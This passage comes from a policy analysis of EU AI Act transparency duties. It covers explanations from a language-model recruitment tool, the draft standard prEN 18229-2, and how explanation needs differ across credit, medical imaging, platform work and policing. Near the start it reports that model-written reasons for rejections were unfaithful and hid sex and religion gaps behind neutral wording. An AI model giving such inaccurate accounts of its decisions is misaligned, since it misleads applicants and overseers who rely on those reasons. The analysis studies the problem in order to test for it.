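| Muslims compared with Christians | −14.2 | −1.55 (significant) |

The result for Muslims is worrying but comes from only eight scenarios. Veldanda also told two of the models to ignore personal characteristics or to explain every decision equally well. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length or tone.

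The study cannot show whether the explanations were faithful, because the models did not make the decisions they justified. It is most relevant to employers that use a model to draft rejection letters. The recruitment vendor could test whether names affect the output by changing only the name in a few hundred cases, using some pairs of names from the same group as a control.

### What could the instructions for use say?

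The vendor could not truthfully write that the tool "explains why it rejected a candidate". It could describe what the tool produces and what its own tests found. With fictional figures, the entry might read:

> With each recommendation, the language model writes a short reason. This can help you find relevant parts of the application, but it is not a reliable record of what led to the recommendation. We tested 2,000 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was a man's or a woman's. The tool recommended only the woman in 75 pairs and only the man in 15. None of the reasons in those 90 pairs mentioned sex. A neutral reason is therefore not evidence that the recommendation was fair, and every reason needs to be checked against the application before you rely on it.

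Disclosing such a difference would not make it lawful, and the vendor should try to remove it before selling the tool. In a reply under Article 86, an employer should not present the model's reason as the main element of the decision. The employer could instead give the reasons its recruiter relied on after checking the application.

As with the loan software, the vendor can make stronger claims about the effect of particular changes. If the tool rejects an applicant who has no driving licence, the vendor can add a licence to the CV, run the tool 30 times and report how often the recommendation changes. The vendor doesn't need access to the model's internal activity to run this test.

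A different design would let the vendor explain more. Young describes using a language model to translate a question into program code, which then computes the answer. The recruitment tool could similarly use the model only to extract facts, such as years of experience and qualifications, and base the recommendation on a published scorecard. A recruiter could check the facts against the CV and add up the points. The vendor could then state exactly how the tool reached each total, but would still have to test whether the model extracts the same facts when the name on the CV changes.

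## Can one standard serve credit, medicine, employment and policing?

The unfinished European standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, would cover the loan software, the recruitment tool, software that reads X-rays and software that helps police assess suspects. The draft follows the Commission's request for standards that apply across sectors. But people in these fields use explanations for different purposes, and EU law already entitles some of them to more explanation than others.

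The table compares typical uses. The reading times are rough estimates.

| | Credit | Medicine | Employment | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Scoring for a €15,000 loan | Marking suspected tumours on chest X-rays | Ranking job applicants, or suspending couriers | Estimating whether a suspect will reoffend |
| Who receives the explanation | Loan officer, applicant | Radiologist | Recruiter, worker, staff representatives | Police officer, supervisory authority, court |
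| What they do with it | Override the score, correct data, reapply | Confirm or dismiss a finding | Choose a candidate, contest a decision, negotiate rules | Decide whether to act, look for errors and discrimination |
| Time available | Minutes for the officer, weeks for the applicant | A minute or two | Minutes for the recruiter, weeks for the worker | Minutes or hours for the officer, months for the court |
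| Data | Income, debts, payment record | Images | CVs, ratings, work records | Criminal records, police reports |
| What stays confidential | The scoring formula | Other patients' data, the model | Other applicants' data, the model | Methods, sources, open investigations |
| Main other law | Consumer credit law, GDPR | Medical device law | Platform work law, labour law, GDPR | Law Enforcement Directive, criminal procedure |
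| Start of the Act's high-risk rules | December 2027 | August 2028 | December 2027 | December 2027, or August 2030 for systems already on the market |

### Credit: a right that has just started

The loan applicant gained another route to an explanation in November 2026. Member states had to apply their national versions of the new Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Article 18(8), which the legal website LawPlayer reproduces, lets the applicant demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment, including its logic and risks, when the assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* adds that she can give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision, and that the lender must tell her about these rights.

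The word "involves" extends the credit directive to refusals in which a loan officer weighs the score with other evidence. The GDPR probably gives no right to an explanation in those cases. The directive also covers ordinary holiday loans, which the Commission's draft guidelines leave outside the high-risk class. But a directive takes effect through national law, so an applicant whose country is late in passing that law cannot enforce the directive directly against a private bank.

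The directive also limits the reasons a lender can properly give. According to the European Parliament's summary, lenders must use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and social networks do not count as a permitted external source. If the vendor's software listed an applicant's online contacts among the reasons for a decision, the explanation would be evidence that the lender had broken the rules.

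Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines on loan origination, which have applied since 2021, banks should understand the inputs, assumptions and limits of the automated models they use for credit decisions. National financial supervisors will also normally enforce the AI Act against banks. These supervisors need to know how a model behaves across thousands of loans, which they cannot learn from a letter to one applicant. The vendor therefore has to prepare explanations for several audiences, even within credit.

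### Medicine: two laws for one device

The Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires manufacturers to state a device's performance, limits and remaining risks in instructions suited to the people who will use it, so hospitals already get much of what Article 13 of the AI Act requires. The regulation does not entitle patients to an explanation of what software found on their X-rays, and neither does Article 86 of the AI Act, which excludes Annex I products. Article 86 can apply to software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, because Annex III lists it separately.

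MDCG (2025), guidance from a group of national device experts, covers how the AI Act and medical device law fit together. OpenRegulatory's explainer, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), says that most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk. Manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing device files, provided the files still cover both laws in full. An imaging company could therefore write one set of instructions for use that covers both.

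MedTech Europe, the device makers' industry association, asked for a single compliance route through device law, similar to the one machinery makers obtained (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). EU legislators did not agree to this in the Digital Omnibus, so the Act's high-risk rules will apply directly to medical devices from August 2028.

Legislators left room for adjustment. The European Parliament and Council's amending regulation requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit duties under the AI Act because product law already gives equal or better protection. Article 13 is one of the articles it can limit. The Commission might decide that medical device law already covers an imaging system's intended purpose and risks, but it would have more trouble finding a device rule equivalent to the clause on explaining outputs.

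Medical devices could still leave the directly applicable part of the Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise device law and amend Annex I. In a May 2026 update, Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* concluded that devices would not get the broad exemption, because legislators had rejected it in the Omnibus. But the revision of device law continued separately. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's text. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December.

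The effect on explanations is uncertain. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, says in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that developers would face the same requirements either way, because the AI Act's requirements would move into device law. That is true only if the Commission copies them in full. According to Gleiss Lutz, the Commission only has to take them into account when it adopts further rules on devices.

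TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September against a "sector exit" from the AI Act. After the committee's decision, TÜV-Verband added that exemptions and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It represents testing companies, which earn money from such checks, while MedTech Europe's members would save money with fewer checks.

### Employment: couriers get more than office workers

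A person rejected by the recruitment tool has to rely on the GDPR and, once it applies, Article 86. A courier who works through an app has much stronger rights under the Platform Work Directive, Directive 2024/2831. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, requires a platform to:

- tell workers, by their first working day, which main parameters its decision-making system uses and how important each one is;
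- explain any decision that the system takes or supports, and provide a contact person who can discuss it;
- give written reasons for suspending an account or refusing payment, no later than the day the decision takes effect;
- answer a request for review within two weeks.

The Platform Work Directive's right to an explanation covers "any decision", whereas Article 86 of the AI Act requires a legal or similarly significant effect. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* tracks each country's progress, and a courier's position in practice will depend on how far their country has got.

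Platforms must tell their workers how important each parameter is, which requires a global explanation of the system as a whole. The credit directive mainly requires an explanation of one person's assessment. A standard written for loans could therefore omit the global explanation that platforms legally owe their workers.

It would also need a rule for closely correlated parameters, such as delivery speed and customer ratings, because retraining can reverse their order of importance. A courier who had been told that speed mattered most might then change how she rides for no reason. Reporting the two as tied, as Caraker and colleagues suggest, would avoid this.

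Explanations at work go to workers' representatives as well as to individual workers. Before a platform introduces a system, it must give the representatives comprehensive information about the main parameters and the grounds for decisions. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay the proportionate costs of an expert if the representatives need one. Representatives in other companies have general rights to information and consultation under EU law, and the AI Act requires employers to tell them before using a high-risk system. EU law does not entitle them to a list of parameters or a paid expert, although national law may.

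The platform directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or to infer their health or trade union membership. If a dispute reaches court, a judge can order the platform to disclose confidential evidence and can take steps to protect that evidence. A platform that left a banned input out of an explanation to protect a trade secret would therefore risk having to disclose it in court.

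### Policing: scrutiny on the suspect's behalf

If software rates a suspect as likely to reoffend and the police ask a court to keep him in custody, he has a strong interest in an explanation but weak rights to one. The Law Enforcement Directive (Directive 2016/680), rather than the GDPR, governs this use of his data. Its right of access does not include the logic behind an automated decision, and national law can restrict access to protect an investigation.

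The AI Act compensates partly by letting other bodies examine the system. The table follows Osborne Clarke's consolidated text and the Law Enforcement Directive.

| Who | What they can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | Instructions for use and the system's display | May lack the expertise or time to find a systematic error |
| Market surveillance authority, either a data protection authority or one that meets similar conditions | Technical documentation | If the police developed the system, the file stays on police premises and staff need security clearance |
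| Equality body or other rights body | Documents it needs for its work, and in some cases the results of a technical test | Requests go through the market surveillance authority |
| Suspect | Case material that criminal procedure entitles the defence to see | The authorities can withhold some of it |
| Data protection authority acting for the suspect | Whether the police processed his data lawfully | It may tell him only that it has made the necessary checks |

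The public sees even less, because police systems go into a non-public section of the EU's database. Equality bodies also have less direct access since the Omnibus, which sends their requests under the Act through the market surveillance authority. They keep any power they have under other laws to question the police directly.

The need for secrecy does not justify every kind of opacity. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening airline passengers, the CJEU ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria, partly because their opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. That could deprive the person of an effective remedy in court. The ruling concerned one directive on passenger data, but a defence lawyer could make the same argument about a reoffending score.

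A standard for police systems would therefore need to specify what an inspector with clearance should be able to reproduce. The inspector might rerun the suspect's case, change one entry at a time and compare the scores of similar people from different ethnic groups. A short list of reasons would be far less useful to an inspector with that access.

### The case for a general standard

A common standard would give everyone the same vocabulary, including a single definition of "user". Authorities could also compare files more easily if vendors reported accuracy, limits and tests under the same headings.

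A single standard would most benefit companies that sell in several fields. A developer whose language model runs in both a recruitment tool and hospital software could document the model once, whereas under separate standards it might have to test and describe the same model several times. The European Parliament and Council want new standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. They expect these standards to build on the general AI standards and to reduce duplicate testing and paperwork.

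Speed is another argument for a general standard. Annex III alone covers eight areas, and given how long the first harmonised standard took, writing a separate transparency standard for each would probably take far too long. Fields without well-funded companies or active consumer groups might wait longest.

### The case for sector standards

MedTech Europe argues for sector rules because device makers already follow a detailed law with its own assessors. Schnurr would also let each field identify which systems need an explanation method. In their 2025 study of European AI standards, Kilian and colleagues also note that general standards are hard to fit to existing sector rules.

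The harms differ as well. A wrong reason for refusing a loan can prevent the applicant from correcting a bad record, while a misleading mark on an X-ray can delay treatment. The readers' expertise also differs. A radiologist can inspect the marked area and judge whether it looks suspicious, but a loan officer cannot tell by looking at a missed payment that it lowered the credit score by 70 points.

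The main difficulty with a single standard is making it as precise as the Commission's checklist requires while still suiting every field. A clause precise enough to test, such as "list the four inputs that lowered the score most", works for a credit score but makes no sense for an X-ray. Loosening the clause to cover both, for example to "indicate the basis of the output", would let a vendor decide for itself what counts as compliance, which could make the standard too vague to enforce.

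Sector standards also have a weakness: lenders and scoring companies would probably supply most of the experts on credit scoring. They could choose a test that is easy to pass and defend it as specialist knowledge. Under a general standard, they would at least have to justify departing from what other fields do.

### A common core for two systems

A compromise would be to standardise vocabulary, required content, process and tests, and let each field decide what form an explanation takes and how good it must be. JTC 21 may have dropped a similar idea when it split the combined draft of EN 18229.

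The table tries out such a core on the loan software and on a fictional system that marks suspected tumours on chest X-rays.

| Core requirement | Loan system | Imaging system |
|---|---|---|
| Define the output | A score from which the bank's cut-off separates approvals and refusals | A suspicion score from 0 to 100 for each marked area |
| Name the reader and the task | A loan officer decides whether to accept or override the score | A radiologist decides whether to order a CT scan |
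| Report where performance is worse | The paired-test figure is 81% overall and 74% for applicants under 25 | The system finds 90% of tumours overall and 70% of those under 1 cm |
| State what the explanation does not support | Lost points do not tell an applicant how to get approved | A mark shows where the system reacted, and does not give the medical reason |
| Fix the method and settings before launch | Record the comparison group in the technical file | Record how the system draws its marks |
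| Test the explanation against the model | Change each listed input, rerun the model and compare the result | Replace the marked area with healthy-looking tissue and rerun the model |
| Test the effect on users | Plant a wrong score among an officer's cases | Plant a missed tumour and a false alarm among scans with known diagnoses |
| Repeat the tests | After each retraining, and after a change to the screen | The same |

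The first five rows work well for both systems. An authority could read either file without learning new terms, and a vendor could not leave out the weaker group or the small tumours. The core also requires both vendors to test whether people catch mistakes, because the clinicians in Jabbour's study often failed to catch them.

Tests of explanations are harder to share across sectors than the table suggests. The loan vendor can replace an input with a typical value, but a patch of lung has no typical value, so the imaging company has to generate artificial tissue. The model might then react to a flaw in the artificial image.

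The core could require both vendors to change the parts of the input that the explanation mentions, rerun the model, and make a comparable change elsewhere in the input as a control. Imaging experts would still have to specify what replaces those parts of an image, because that choice can change the result. Part of the test therefore belongs in a sector annex, so the compromise only partly works here.

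The form of the explanation must differ too. Counterfactuals suit borrowers but not radiologists, who get more use from a mark on the scan showing where to look, perhaps beside similar past scans with confirmed diagnoses.

The loan vendor also has to give the bank the information it needs to write to the applicant, because the bank owes her an explanation. The AI Act places no similar duty on the imaging company. A hospital might still want plain-language material for patients, but requiring it would go beyond the Act.

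The two fields also differ in how easily a system's output can be checked. A hospital can often learn from a biopsy or a later scan whether a finding was correct, so the imaging company can plant errors in cases with known diagnoses. The loan vendor can't check refusals this way and would do better to use confirmed errors in the refused applicants' data.

A single threshold would be hard to justify. Suppose the standards for credit and medicine both allowed explanations to be wrong 5% of the time. A large bank could then give the wrong main reason for 1,000 decisions a year. At a hospital that screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a tumour, the software could correctly raise an alarm but mark the wrong place for five of those patients. The radiologist might look there, see healthy tissue and dismiss the alarm.

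Five patients are far fewer than 1,000 applicants, but each patient might lose months of treatment. The radiologist is also more likely to notice the bad mark than the officer is to notice a false reason. The core of the standard could require every field to justify its threshold by estimating how many people an error would affect, how badly, and who could catch it. The estimates would differ between fields, but outsiders could compare the reasoning.

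Policing would need one further change to the core. Vendors could write the same content, but they would have to put some of it in a restricted version for the supervisory authority. A public version could still state the system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and its error rates for different groups, because none of that normally reveals how the police are investigating a particular person.

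### Who would write the sector annexes?

Of the four fields, legislators have provided for this work only in medicine. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that support joint compliance with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must also publish guidelines on combining the Act with the product laws in Section A of that annex, which include those on medical devices. Either process could produce an imaging annex, unless legislators move medical devices out of Section A first.

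The laws on consumer credit, platform work and police data are not in Annex I, so the same duties do not apply to them. Banking supervisors could publish a threshold for loan explanations, and data protection authorities could publish one for police systems. But following that guidance would not give a vendor a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, while following the common core alone would give it one for whatever the core covered.

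The Commission could itself request sector annexes to prEN 18229-2 to avoid that result. Credit would be a sensible place to start because its inputs are mostly figures that a vendor can change and test, scoring companies already have years of loan records, and lenders must now answer requests under the Consumer Credit Directive whether or not a standard exists.
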